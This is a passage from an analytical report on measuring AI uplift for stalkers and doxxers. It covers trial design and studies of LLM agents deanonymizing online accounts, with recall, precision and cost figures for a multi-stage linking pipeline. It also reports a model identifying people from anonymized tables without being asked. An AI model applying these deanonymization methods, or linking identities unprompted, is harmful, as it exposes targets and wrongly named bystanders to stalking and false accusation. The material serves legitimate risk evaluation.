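Herley argues that targeted attackers are at a disadvantage because attending to each victim takes human time. Carlini and colleagues argue that LLMs remove the need for that time, so an attack can reach many people and still be tailored to each of them. In their simple model, an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. Tailoring raises the profit per victim, and automation keeps the number of victims high.

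To test the idea, they used half a million emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. They sorted the emails by employee, gave each of the 150 collections to a model, and asked it to describe everyone the employee wrote to. Without being told what to look for, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague. No other model they tried could do this reliably. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole dataset would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee.

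Those were early-2025 prices. In 2026 Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each attempt to identify an anonymous account. At that rate, the $2,800 from Herley's spam campaign would cover between 700 and 2,800 people instead of 386. That is still far fewer than 350 million emails, but it is plenty for a group that wants to expose a few hundred political opponents.

Carlini and colleagues are less worried than Herley about mistakes. They say that if 10% of attempts fail because the model has made something up, the attacker loses only 10% of the potential value. That is right when a failed attempt costs almost nothing. But suppose every attempt costs $8 and a successful one brings in $10. A 10% failure rate then cuts the average income per attempt from $10 to $9 and halves the profit from $2 to $1. The loss is greater still if a false match leads to a wasted trip across the country.

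Another of their experiments shows how expensive rare targets can be to find. They had a model search a million random images from the web for sensitive financial documents, at about one cent per image. It flagged 210 images, 12 of which contained real sensitive information. The search cost roughly $10,000, or over $800 for each of those 12, not counting the time people spent checking the other flagged images.

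Reducing the attention each target requires weakens Herley's conclusion but doesn't reverse it. It helps attackers most when they have many plausible targets and little work left after identifying them, which describes a careless doxxing group fairly well. Carlini and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who are after a few specific individuals. For those attackers, testing the automated step is justified only if automation could raise their success rate.

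### How DeepMind combined the two criteria

Google DeepMind's cyberattack framework uses elements of both positions. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for stages to test that had required a lot of time, skill or ingenuity from attackers, and also favored attacks where AI seemed likely to help. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by now an old model, then solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges linked to the bottlenecks they had identified. Its success rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection and attribution, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting software flaws.

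Testing only hard steps where AI seems likely to help saves money, because there is little point in testing a step that AI can't affect. But an evaluator who does this partly assumes what the test is meant to find out, which is whether AI helps with a step. If the evaluator wrongly guesses that AI won't help with a step, they never test it and so won't discover the mistake. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the results that AI mostly helps with attackers' hardest steps, because the evaluators picked hard steps where help seemed likely.

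The combination also makes it unclear why a step is missing. Evaluators may have left it out because attackers find it easy, though it could become limiting after other steps improve, or because AI seemed useless there, which might change with the next model. It is better to rate each step twice, once for how much improving it would help the attacker and once for how much AI might improve it, and to publish both ratings.

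### A rule for choosing the step

The evaluator can combine the two ratings in a single calculation. For each step, they estimate the lowest and highest effect AI might plausibly have, then calculate how many attacks would be completed at each extreme, keeping the other steps at their best estimates. The step with the largest difference between the two results is the one to test, unless a step with a slightly smaller difference is much easier to test.

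The table applies this to a stalker with one target, using the success rates without AI from the earlier example and invented guesses for the AI's effect. The other steps stay at the middle of their ranges.

| Step | Success without AI | Plausible success with AI | Chain success across that range | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | 30% | 50% to 80% | 13.9% to 22.2% | 8.3 points |
| Address | 70% | 70% to 75% | 17.4% to 18.6% | 1.2 points |
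| Confirmation | 60% | 60% to 90% | 14.4% to 21.6% | 7.2 points |
| Physical approach | 50% | 50% to 52% | 17.7% to 18.4% | 0.7 points |

The physical approach is probably the least reliable step once the stalker has AI, but testing it would be a waste because AI is unlikely to change it much. Linking is a slightly better step to test than confirmation. If earlier tests had already narrowed the range for linking to between 65% and 70%, confirmation would clearly be the better one to test.

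The doxxing group can confirm only 10 targets a week. Faster linking can't raise its output above that, so a linking test can't change the estimate. If AI might cut confirmation to one hour, output could be anywhere from 10 to 30 targets a week, so confirmation is the step to test. For the husband whose wife has fled, a linking test can't change the estimate either, and the test should measure whether AI can infer her new address from what he already knows.

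In practice, the choice usually comes down to a few situations:

| Situation | What to test |
|---|---|
| The automated step is also the limiting step | That step |
| Another step is limiting, and AI might help with it | The limiting step, or the part of it that a laboratory can reproduce |
| Another step is limiting, AI can't help with it, and the attacker has one target | The success rate of the automated step, if it is still uncertain |
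| Another step is limiting, AI can't help with it, and a group divides up the work | Nothing for now; report that the expected uplift is small |
| The limiting step is unknown | Timed searches without AI first; then the step with the widest gap |
| Steps strongly affect each other, and there is money for a large trial | The chain as far as a confirmed address |
| A developer releases a new model | The automated step again, as a cheap warning |

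A cheap warning test needs a threshold, which for the doxxing group is three hours to link an account. Below that, the group can link accounts faster than it can confirm them, so confirmation becomes the limiting step. A developer should keep measuring linking until its model brings the time under three hours, after which the money is better spent on testing confirmation.

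## Running the comparison with and without AI

Whichever step an evaluator chooses, the test compares people who search with AI to people who search without it. The most reliable version is a randomized controlled trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to search with or without the AI. Most of the decisions that affect the result come before anyone starts searching.

### Defining success

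Success should mean a correct, current and confirmed answer. Depending on the attacker, that could be the real name behind an account or the target's current address. A long, convincing dossier about the wrong person is a failure, and so is an address where the target no longer lives.

The evaluator needs to record the right answer before the trial starts, and whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which participants had AI. Participants should be able to answer "I don't know" and should say how sure they are, because otherwise the evaluator can't tell a lucky guess from a confirmed match.

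Measuring an easier outcome can reverse the result. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to find security weaknesses in a test network, and let an AI agent work on it alone. The agent produced 22 valid findings, about four times the average for people without AI. But it never got into the internal part of the network, while 3 of the 20 people without AI did. The agent would therefore rank well ahead of this group on findings but behind it on break-ins.

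### What the control group gets

The control group should have ordinary search engines, people-search sites and some money to buy reports, so that the comparison matches the definition of uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of control for harmful tasks in general. It also recommends a third condition in which the AI works alone, which shows whether assisted participants add anything to the model's answer or just pass it on.

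Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. In the network test, 65% of people with AI got into the internal network and 15% of people without it did, a ratio of 4.3. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability. This would be hasty in a small trial, because when none of 20 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

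It has become hard to keep AI out of the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave their control group laptops that blocked chatbots and AI search summaries, but 4 of the 76 people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. One suggestion was an amnesty at the end of the trial, when participants can admit to cheating without a penalty.

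A control group using a search engine without any AI is increasingly artificial, but it is the right comparison for estimating the total uplift from AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about what it adds to the models people already have. Measuring that requires a control group with access to those models.

### Choosing participants

Evaluators can't recruit actual stalkers, so they must use stand-ins. An attacker's knowledge and skill are fairly easy to match. To imitate a former partner, evaluators could give participants a file on the target's relatives, habits and old addresses. To imitate a doxxing group, they could recruit people who spend a lot of time online but have no training in investigation. Professional investigators would be a poor choice for either, because they already do well without AI.

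Motivation is harder to match. Someone earning an hourly wage may stop at the first plausible answer, while an obsessive would keep going. A bonus for correct answers helps, and a deduction for naming the wrong person could imitate a stalker's caution. But bonuses give the control group a reason to cheat. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) argue that most participants in their written tasks had little reason to cheat because they were paid hourly with no performance bonus.

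Participants' skill with AI also affects how much uplift a study finds. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups. An evaluator could also test participants' skill with AI beforehand and balance the groups on it.

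### Finding people to search for

Consenting volunteers can check the answers themselves. In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) recruited 14 cybersecurity professionals from their own network, all with public Facebook and LinkedIn profiles. An AI system read each person's profiles and wrote a report, which the person then checked. The system got 711 facts right and 15 wrong, and it missed 25. Participants gave its guesses about things they hadn't stated, such as how careful they were about privacy, an average rating of 4.73 out of 5. Each report cost about $0.16 and took eight and a half minutes.

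The system also predicted which of four personalized approaches each participant would prefer. It picked their first choice about 52% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. This suggests AI could help an attacker contact a target as well as find one, although nobody tried the approaches on the participants.

These results don't measure uplift, because Casoria and Romano compared the AI with older text-processing software instead of human searchers. The system also started from profiles under people's own names, so it didn't have to link an account to a person. Participants may have been too generous in rating guesses that sounded like them. Casoria and Romano report that the system found 96.6% of the facts, and they call this a lower bound because people forget what they have made public. But if a participant forgets a fact that the system also missed, the figure is too high.

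Volunteers are probably easier to find than the people an evaluator worries about most, since a woman hiding from her husband, for example, is unlikely to sign up. Volunteers also can't consent on behalf of their relatives or namesakes. In the network test by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with AI went beyond the targets they had permission to test, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. An evaluator should expect people to do something similar when the search is for a person, and should watch for it and stop it.

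Synthetic people avoid these risks and let the evaluator change one clue at a time. Ko and colleagues built test cases with known answers partly because real anonymized records with known owners are scarce and risky to release. They also had an agent study 40 real search histories that AOL released in 2006, and could corroborate 10 of the identities it proposed. They reported a count, not a success rate, because they didn't know how many of the histories could be linked to a person.

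Invented lives tend to be too tidy, with few namesakes or outdated records. Real people-search sites won't list invented people, so the evaluator has to build a mock site, and a poor one would handicap the control group. Models may also behave differently if they notice that the setting is artificial. Baek, Noh and colleagues found this in some of their tests in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, although they had tried to make their simulated workplaces realistic by leaving in irrelevant files and adjusting the dates on records.

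The remaining option is to take accounts whose owners have publicly linked them to their names and remove the identifying details, as Lermen and colleagues did. The writing is real and the owners' identities are known, but these people weren't trying to hide, so success rates will probably be too high. They also may not have agreed to take part.

Stripped or synthetic accounts make sense for linking, and volunteers for finding and confirming addresses. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that before relying on a stand-in task, evaluators check that its results predict results on similar tasks. An evaluator could do this by having the same participants search for both synthetic people and volunteers.

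### How many participants

Suppose 20% of the control group will find the right answer, and the evaluator wants to be able to detect a rise to 40%. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when AI makes no difference, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 81.1, which rounds up to 82 people per group.

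Some researchers want stricter standards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a 0.5% significance level for new causal claims, which would take 139 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% level but want a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, which would take 134 per group, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. Meeting both standards would take 205 per group. If the trial will inform a decision about releasing a model, a limited budget seems better spent on the higher chance of detection.

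Giving each participant several targets reduces the number of participants needed, but less than proportionally, because a good searcher tends to do well on all of them. With five targets each and a correlation of 0.2 between the same person's results, 30 participants per group would be enough. The targets should vary between participants, or the trial will mostly measure how hard five particular people are to find.

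The biggest risk is misjudging the control group's success rate. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of their control group and 40.4% of their AI group to complete the main laboratory tasks, so about 75 people per group looked sufficient. Only 6.6% of the control group and 5.2% of the AI group completed them. With a control group rate of 6.6%, an evaluator would need about 320 people per group to detect even a doubling. Hong and colleagues had run a pilot, but it made the tasks look easier than they were.

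*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) puts less weight on these calculations. It argues that there is no objective way to set an ideal study size and that studies should aim to understand how different people work with AI, though it still favors large studies over small ones. An evaluator who doesn't yet know where attempts fail could learn a lot by closely watching ten people.

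### Assigning, limiting and recording

With few participants, randomly assigned groups can differ in skill by chance. Yu and colleagues paired people with similar experience and then randomly gave AI to one person in each pair. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of how people fix security flaws in software, has each participant do two tasks with AI and two without. This design needs fewer people, but participants may use what they learned from the AI in later tasks without it, so the order has to vary.

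Participants' time and money limits should match the attacker's. A doxxing volunteer might get three hours and a few dollars per target, and the money has to cover both AI charges and people-search reports. A trial can't give participants the months that an obsessive stalker might spend, but it can record when they succeed. If many are still finding answers just before the deadline, they would have found more in a longer trial.

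The AI should stay the same throughout the comparison. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the trial measured a changing set of tools. Updates to a single model can also matter. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had noticed a model refusing more often after an update. Evaluators should ask the developer for a fixed version of the model.

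For each step, the evaluator should record the time taken, the money spent, the answer, whether it was correct, and whether the participant settled on the wrong person. Wrong-person identifications need their own column because, unlike blank answers, they can harm a stranger. If a participant never reaches a step, the evaluator should record that instead of a success or failure. Baek and colleagues do this in their safety tests because an agent that gives up early would otherwise seem safe.

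### Step substitution

These records show where attempts fail, but they don't allow a fair comparison at the later steps. The two groups start out alike, but by the confirmation step the AI group is also working on harder targets that people without AI never managed to link. AI could then appear to make people worse at confirmation.

Step substitution avoids this problem. The evaluator gives some randomly chosen participants the correct answer to one step and measures how much their final success rate rises. The step whose answer helps most is the limiting step.

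The table illustrates this using the success rates from the earlier example, where AI helps only with linking. Success here means a confirmed address.

| Correct answer supplied | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 28.1% |
| Name | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Address | 18.0% | 40.2% |
| Confirmation | 21.0% | 46.9% |

Without AI, supplying the name more than triples the success rate, so linking is the limiting step. With AI, supplying confirmation helps most. When the name is supplied, the success rate is the same with and without AI, which matches the earlier result that a former partner gets no uplift.

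These figures assume the steps don't affect each other. In a real trial, participants who receive the name may use the time they save to work longer on later steps. To exclude this effect, the evaluator can shorten the deadline by the time linking usually takes.

To replace the step of finding the name, the evaluator can give participants the name at the start. To replace the step of finding the address, the evaluator should give them the address only after they have found the right name, since an address could reveal the name. To replace the confirmation step, the evaluator tells participants whether each address they submit is correct. The number of submissions needs a limit, or participants could try the address of everyone in the state with that name.

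Hong and colleagues did something similar in their laboratory trial. They supplied ready-made plasmids, small rings of DNA, for the virus production task, so participants who had failed to make plasmids in an earlier task could still attempt it. But everyone got the same plasmids, so the trial couldn't measure how much having them helped.

The method works best when one step matters far more than the others. Without AI, about 76 people per group would be enough to show that supplying the name helps more than supplying confirmation. With AI, the gap between the two is five percentage points, and detecting it would take about 1,600 people per group. The evaluator should report a result that close as a tie. The gains are upper limits, because a real AI wouldn't give the right answer every time.

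### What recent trials found

Recent trials in biology and cybersecurity show that a model's own test scores can overstate or understate what people achieve with it.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often did better than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of the models. The assignment wasn't fully random, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

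Hong and colleagues tested novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks and found that AI did not significantly increase the work they completed, but the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models date from mid-2025, so newer ones may help more.

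Laboratory work depends on manual skill, which may explain much of the difference between these two trials. Collecting posts, linking them to a name and looking up an address are closer to the computer tasks, so uplift may be larger for those steps than for watching a house or following a car.

In the network test by Yu and colleagues, the agent alone did worse at getting into the internal network than most people did with its help. But the agent had only one solo run, and a stronger model might not need a person's help. The highest score went to someone working without AI, so the average is a poor guide to how the most skilled attackers perform.

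An AI-only score on linking could therefore overstate or understate how much the model helps people search for a person. Participants might ignore a correct name that the model suggests, or they might complete a search that the model would have abandoned.

### Safeguards on and off

Hong and colleagues turned off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model, but it may exaggerate the uplift from the product the public can buy. The best design has one AI group with safeguards and one without, and the difference between their results shows how much protection the safeguards give. If a search in the group with safeguards fails because the model refused, it still counts as a failure, but the evaluator should record the refusal.

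Evaluators shouldn't assume that safeguards make much difference. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. Safeguards against identifying people may work better or worse, and only a trial comparing groups with and without AI would show which.

### What to publish and when to retest

A full account of a successful search method would help attackers. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, its prompts and its tool settings, and Casoria and Romano withheld participants' raw data. But readers need enough detail to interpret the results, and one expert told Paskov and colleagues that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week. An evaluator can safely publish the time limit, the participants' starting knowledge, the tools the control group had, the model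 version and the success rate at each step. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes could hold the sensitive details and review the design before the trial begins.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running a new human trial only when the prediction crosses a threshold, to avoid repeating the trial for every new model. This could work once there are many comparable trials to base the predictions on. Until then, an evaluator can run each new model alone on the same targets and bring back human participants when a model is markedly better at the limiting step.

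A trial can also go out of date while the model stays the same. People get better at using AI, developers change their safeguards, and data brokers add or remove records. Each repeat of the trial therefore needs a new control group, because comparing this year's AI users with last year's control group would mix the effects of all these changes.

### Common failures

Many problems leave a recognizable pattern in the results:

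| Failure | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The control group used AI | Control participants suddenly speed up, or name the same wrong people as the AI group |
| The task was too hard | Final success is near zero in both groups, though one group gets further through the steps |
| The task was too easy | Nearly everyone succeeds, and the groups differ only in time |
| The outcome rewarded plausible dossiers | The AI group submits many more answers but few more correct ones |
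| The model already knew the target | It gives the right name almost at once, without searching |
| Participants didn't know how to use the AI | The AI does better alone than with their help |
| Participants weren't motivated | Many stop long before the deadline with a low-confidence answer |
| The model or its safeguards changed | Success or refusal rates jump on a particular date |
| The evaluator counted unreached steps as successes | A later step has a high success rate, but few people attempted it |
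| People dropped out unevenly | One group loses more participants, and those who remain were more skilled at the start |

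## Measuring identification from text

Linking an account to a name had the weakest data of any step in the no-AI price list, but it is now the step researchers have tested most with AI. Two 2026 studies, by Lermen and colleagues and by Ko and colleagues, provide much of the evidence. Both build on attacks carried out on real data about twenty years ago.

### The Netflix and AOL cases

In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from about 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings could often find that person's record, even if the rating dates were off by two weeks and some of the ratings were wrong. The attack works because hardly any two people rate the same combination of less popular films. Narayanan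 and Shmatikov then used ratings from the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of some known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences.

Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the method also had to detect when the target's records were missing. Narayanan and Shmatikov pointed out that a real attacker may have no way to learn whether a match is right.

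In the same year, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at the New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, from her searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. She confirmed that the searches were hers after a reporter read part of the list to her (quoted in Battelle, 2006).

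Ko and colleagues repeated both attacks with AI agents. For Netflix, they drew 1,000 users at random and gave the agent a few of one user's ratings, after shifting the dates by up to three weeks and changing about half the ratings by one star. With eight ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 99.0% of the time and the 2008 method 98.8%, so when there was plenty of data, the agent's main advantage was that nobody had to write a specialized program. With only two ratings, GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the old method at its better setting. Claude 4.5 did no better than the old method with two ratings, averaging 53.3%.

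In the AOL rerun, Ko and colleagues corroborated 10 identities from 40 search histories. That figure is less useful because they chose the 40, out of about 1.6 million, for repeatedly mentioning the same places, jobs, institutions or niche interests. An ordinary history would be harder to match to a person.

### The web agent

Guesses about anonymous accounts are hard to check, so Lermen and colleagues started with people whose names they already knew. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts and removed anything that would lead straight to the user, such as their name, username or personal website, but left in employers, universities, hobbies and colleagues' names. An agent with web search then tried to name the user.

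Lermen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on two small groups of Reddit users and on redacted interviews in which scientists described how they use AI.

| Targets | Number | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users in a career forum | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |
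| Scientists in redacted interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 27% | 82% |

The Hacker News counts add up to 337, one short of the total. The interview results are less certain than the others because there was no answer key and the researchers judged the matches by hand. But the interview participants were the only targets whose identities somebody had tried to hide.

The agent cost $1 to $4 per attempt, or about $1.50 to $6 for each Hacker News user it named correctly. The placeholder estimate for doing the same work by hand was $100 to $3,000 per attempt.

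Recall was much lower for the career forum, probably because those users mostly discussed software engineering in general terms and seldom mentioned an employer or a project. Identification rates also vary by occupation. In *AgentDoxx*, which used synthetic interviews based on real people, models confidently and correctly named an average of 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor's university, research topic and publications appear together online and identify one person, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast.

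### A limiting step inside linking

The web agent's results don't show which part of linking is difficult. To find out, Lermen and colleagues built a second system that looks for a match in a fixed pool of profiles instead of on the web. It has four stages, and they could measure how much each one added:

1. Extract: reduce a person's posts to a summary of identifying facts.
2. Search: compare summaries and draw up a shortlist of similar profiles.
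3. Reason: have a model read the shortlist and choose the best match.
4. Calibrate: score how likely each match is to be right, so that the system can withhold the doubtful ones.

The last stage lets an evaluator set the precision in advance and measure how many people the system can still identify. In one test, the system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A stalker would search in this direction to find a victim's hidden account. In another test, the researchers split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, discarding a year of comments in between. They then tried to match each earlier part to one of 10,000 later parts.

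| Stages used | LinkedIn to Hacker News: recall at 90% precision | Same test: recall at 99% precision | Split Reddit histories: recall at 90% precision | Same test: recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With reasoning and a ranking of all the guesses | not used | not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

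In the LinkedIn test, reasoning raised recall at 99% precision from 4.4% to 45.1%, or from about 43 people to about 445. The shortlist was the same in both cases. Candidates were easy to retrieve, so the limiting step within linking was choosing among them. An evaluator who measured only how often the shortlist included the right account would have missed most of the improvement.

However, "choosing" here includes both picking the right account and judging which picks to trust. The reasoning stage in the LinkedIn test also produced the confidence scores, so the jump reflects both abilities. In the Reddit test, which separates them, the right profile was among the top 15 candidates for about 80% of users and ranked first for about 60%. Letting a model choose from the 15 raised recall at 99% precision by only about 4 points. Ranking all the guesses against each other by plausibility added another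 18. That ranking needs a large batch of guesses, so it would help someone who wants to identify thousands of people but not a stalker with one target.

The figures at 99% precision are also fragile. In the LinkedIn test, 45.1% recall at 99% precision means about 445 right answers and only four or five wrong ones, so a few more mistakes would change the result a lot. A separate analysis of pool size by Lermen and colleagues gives 33.0% recall at that precision for the same 89,000 accounts. At 90% precision, the two analyses agree to within about a percentage point.

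On the open web, retrieving the right person can be harder than picking them out of the results. The fixed-pool tests always included the right account, but a web search may never bring up the right page. In *AgentDoxx*, the models named the right person 91.2% of the time when that person appeared anywhere in the search results, but even the best configuration retrieved the right person for only 53.3% of the interviews. An evaluator should therefore record whether the right person was among the candidates, as well as whether the model chose them.

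Three models identified 15% to 28% of the people in *AgentDoxx* even with web search turned off, apparently because their training data included information about those people. Blocking web searches would therefore protect people with a public profile less than it would protect private people.

### More candidates and more text

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target. With reasoning, recall in the LinkedIn test at 90% precision fell from 68.3% among 1,000 candidates to 55.2% among 89,000. With search alone, it fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results in which the reasoning system's recall drops by about 9 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the pool. Extending the line well beyond the pool sizes they tested gives about 45% recall among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million.

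The amount of text in common mattered even more. In another test, they took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in a large general forum and in smaller specialist ones, and treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts. The system saw only film reviews, without details such as jobs or home towns.

| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
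| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |
| All | 9,781 | 8.5% |

Overall recall was low because nearly half the users had only one film in common, even after the researchers excluded everyone with none. A single average does not show this sixteenfold difference. Someone who has posted about the same interests for ten years under two names is in far more danger than someone who opened a second account last month to ask one question. Evaluators should therefore report recall separately for different amounts of text.

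### When most targets can't be identified

In all these tests, every target had a match to find. On a real list of anonymous accounts, many owners will have left too little information to be identified. As a rough guide to how many, *AgentDoxx* ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews in the redacted collection, and the agent consistently named the same person for only 43 of them (3.4%). A better method may have identified others, and some of the 43 identifications may be wrong.

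Suppose 5% of targets are identifiable and an attacker runs the web agent on 1,000 accounts. At 67% recall, the agent correctly names 33 of the 50 identifiable owners. If it still names the wrong person in 25 of every 338 attempts, it also produces 74 wrong names. Its precision falls from 90% to 31%, and the cost per correct name rises to $30–$120.

This calculation assumes that the agent guesses wrongly about unidentifiable people as often as it did about identifiable ones. The general formula, from Lermen and colleagues, keeps the two groups separate:

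*Precision* = *πR* / (*πR* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *π* is the base rate and *R* is recall. *M* is the share of identifiable targets for whom the system names the wrong person, and *F* is the share of unidentifiable targets for whom it names anyone. In the Hacker News test, *M* was 7.4%, but the test couldn't measure *F* because all its targets were identifiable.

If the agent never gave a name for people who can't be identified, *F* would be zero and precision would stay at 90%. The agent failed to identify 111 Hacker News users, and it gave a wrong name for 25 of them, or 22.5%. If it gave wrong names as often for people who can't be identified, precision would be only 13%. The 31% is therefore within a very wide range, which could be narrowed by testing the agent on people with no match.

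Lermen and colleagues ran such a test on the fixed-pool system but not on the web agent. They added 5,000 Reddit users with no match in the pool, then raised the confidence cut-off as the assumed base rate fell. Even when only one target in 10,000 had a match, the system with reasoning kept at least 9% recall at 90% precision. An attacker can therefore keep precision high by giving up most of the recall. In the example with 1,000 accounts, 9% recall would mean four or five correct names instead of 33, with hardly any wrong ones.

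A test with 5,000 unidentifiable people is too small to establish the result for a base rate of one in 10,000. To keep 90% precision at that base rate, the system could name someone for no more than about one unidentifiable person in a million. Even if it named nobody for any of the 5,000, the true rate of false matches could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, which would bring precision below 2%. At a base rate of 5%, the same rate of false matches would leave precision close to 90%.

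A large test on real data also had a very low success rate. The European Commission is requiring Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymized search data with competitors. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find the searches of 98,501 real people, many of them speakers at public events. With help from AI models, they proposed matches for 1,972. Alphabet, which funded the study, checked the matches against its account records. It found 93 right and 1,118 wrong, and could not settle the other 761. Fewer than one in twelve of the settled matches was correct.

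Each record in this anonymized search data linked at most three searches, which is much less information than a forum account contains. The low precision therefore can't be applied directly to Reddit or Hacker News, but it shows how few suspected matches can be real when most targets can't be found.

### Wrong names and confirmation

If the attacker in the 5% example published every name, they would expose 33 of the people they were after and 74 bystanders. A wrongly named person probably lives in the same city as the target or has the same job, which makes the accusation believable, and it is hard for them to prove that they didn't write an anonymous post. In *AgentDoxx*, when a model had retrieved the right person but gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. A defense that misleads the model may therefore protect the target but cause someone else to be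 accused.

An attacker who wants to avoid this has to work out which names are right without the answer keys the researchers had for most of their tests. The model's own confidence helps. In *AgentDoxx*, keeping only high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest configurations with web search. However, every interview in that set was based on a findable person, so these figures have the same base-rate problem.

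Human review helped, but most matches were still wrong. In the search-data test, 11.3% of matches were correct when a team member had reviewed them, compared with 5.2% when the model's proposals went straight to Alphabet. d'Entremont and colleagues conclude that an attacker without a reliable outside check couldn't tell the true matches from the false ones. They estimate that each correct match took three hours of work, costing about €105, excluding the time Alphabet spent checking.

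Confirmation can then easily become the limiting step for a careful attacker. Checking all 107 names at three hours each, the invented figure from the earlier example, would take about 320 hours, or nearly ten hours per correct name. A better linking model would help mainly by making fewer wrong guesses. Models might also help with the checking, but rereading the posts that produced a match is a weaker test than finding new evidence.

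### InferLink

Ko and colleagues also studied when models link records to people, and whether they do it without being asked. In their InferLink benchmark, a model receives two invented tables of ten records each, one with identified people and one anonymized. Exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns, two of which contain rare details that can identify that person. These details concern personal habits, places and times, or a mixture of the two.

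Each pair of tables comes with three different requests. In the first, the user asks for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In the second, the user asks the model to find anyone who appears in both tables. In the third, the user asks for a particular person's anonymous record. With 20 pairs of tables for each kind of detail, this makes 180 test cases.

| What the user asks for | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
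|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Anyone who appears in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| A particular person's anonymous record | 72% | 85% | 98% |

The figures measure how often the model identified the right person. The wording of the request greatly affected GPT-5, which seldom identified anyone unless the user asked it to. Claude 4.5 usually did so without being asked, so a user with no bad intentions could learn who somebody is.

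Knowing the target helped o4-mini most. Some of that gain arises because a known target leaves ten possible pairs of records instead of a hundred. GPT-5's average didn't rise, partly because it began to refuse some requests. When the clues were places and times and the user was looking for a particular person, it refused a quarter of the requests, and its success rate dropped from 90% to 65%. Ko and colleagues suspect that this combination looked like tracking someone.

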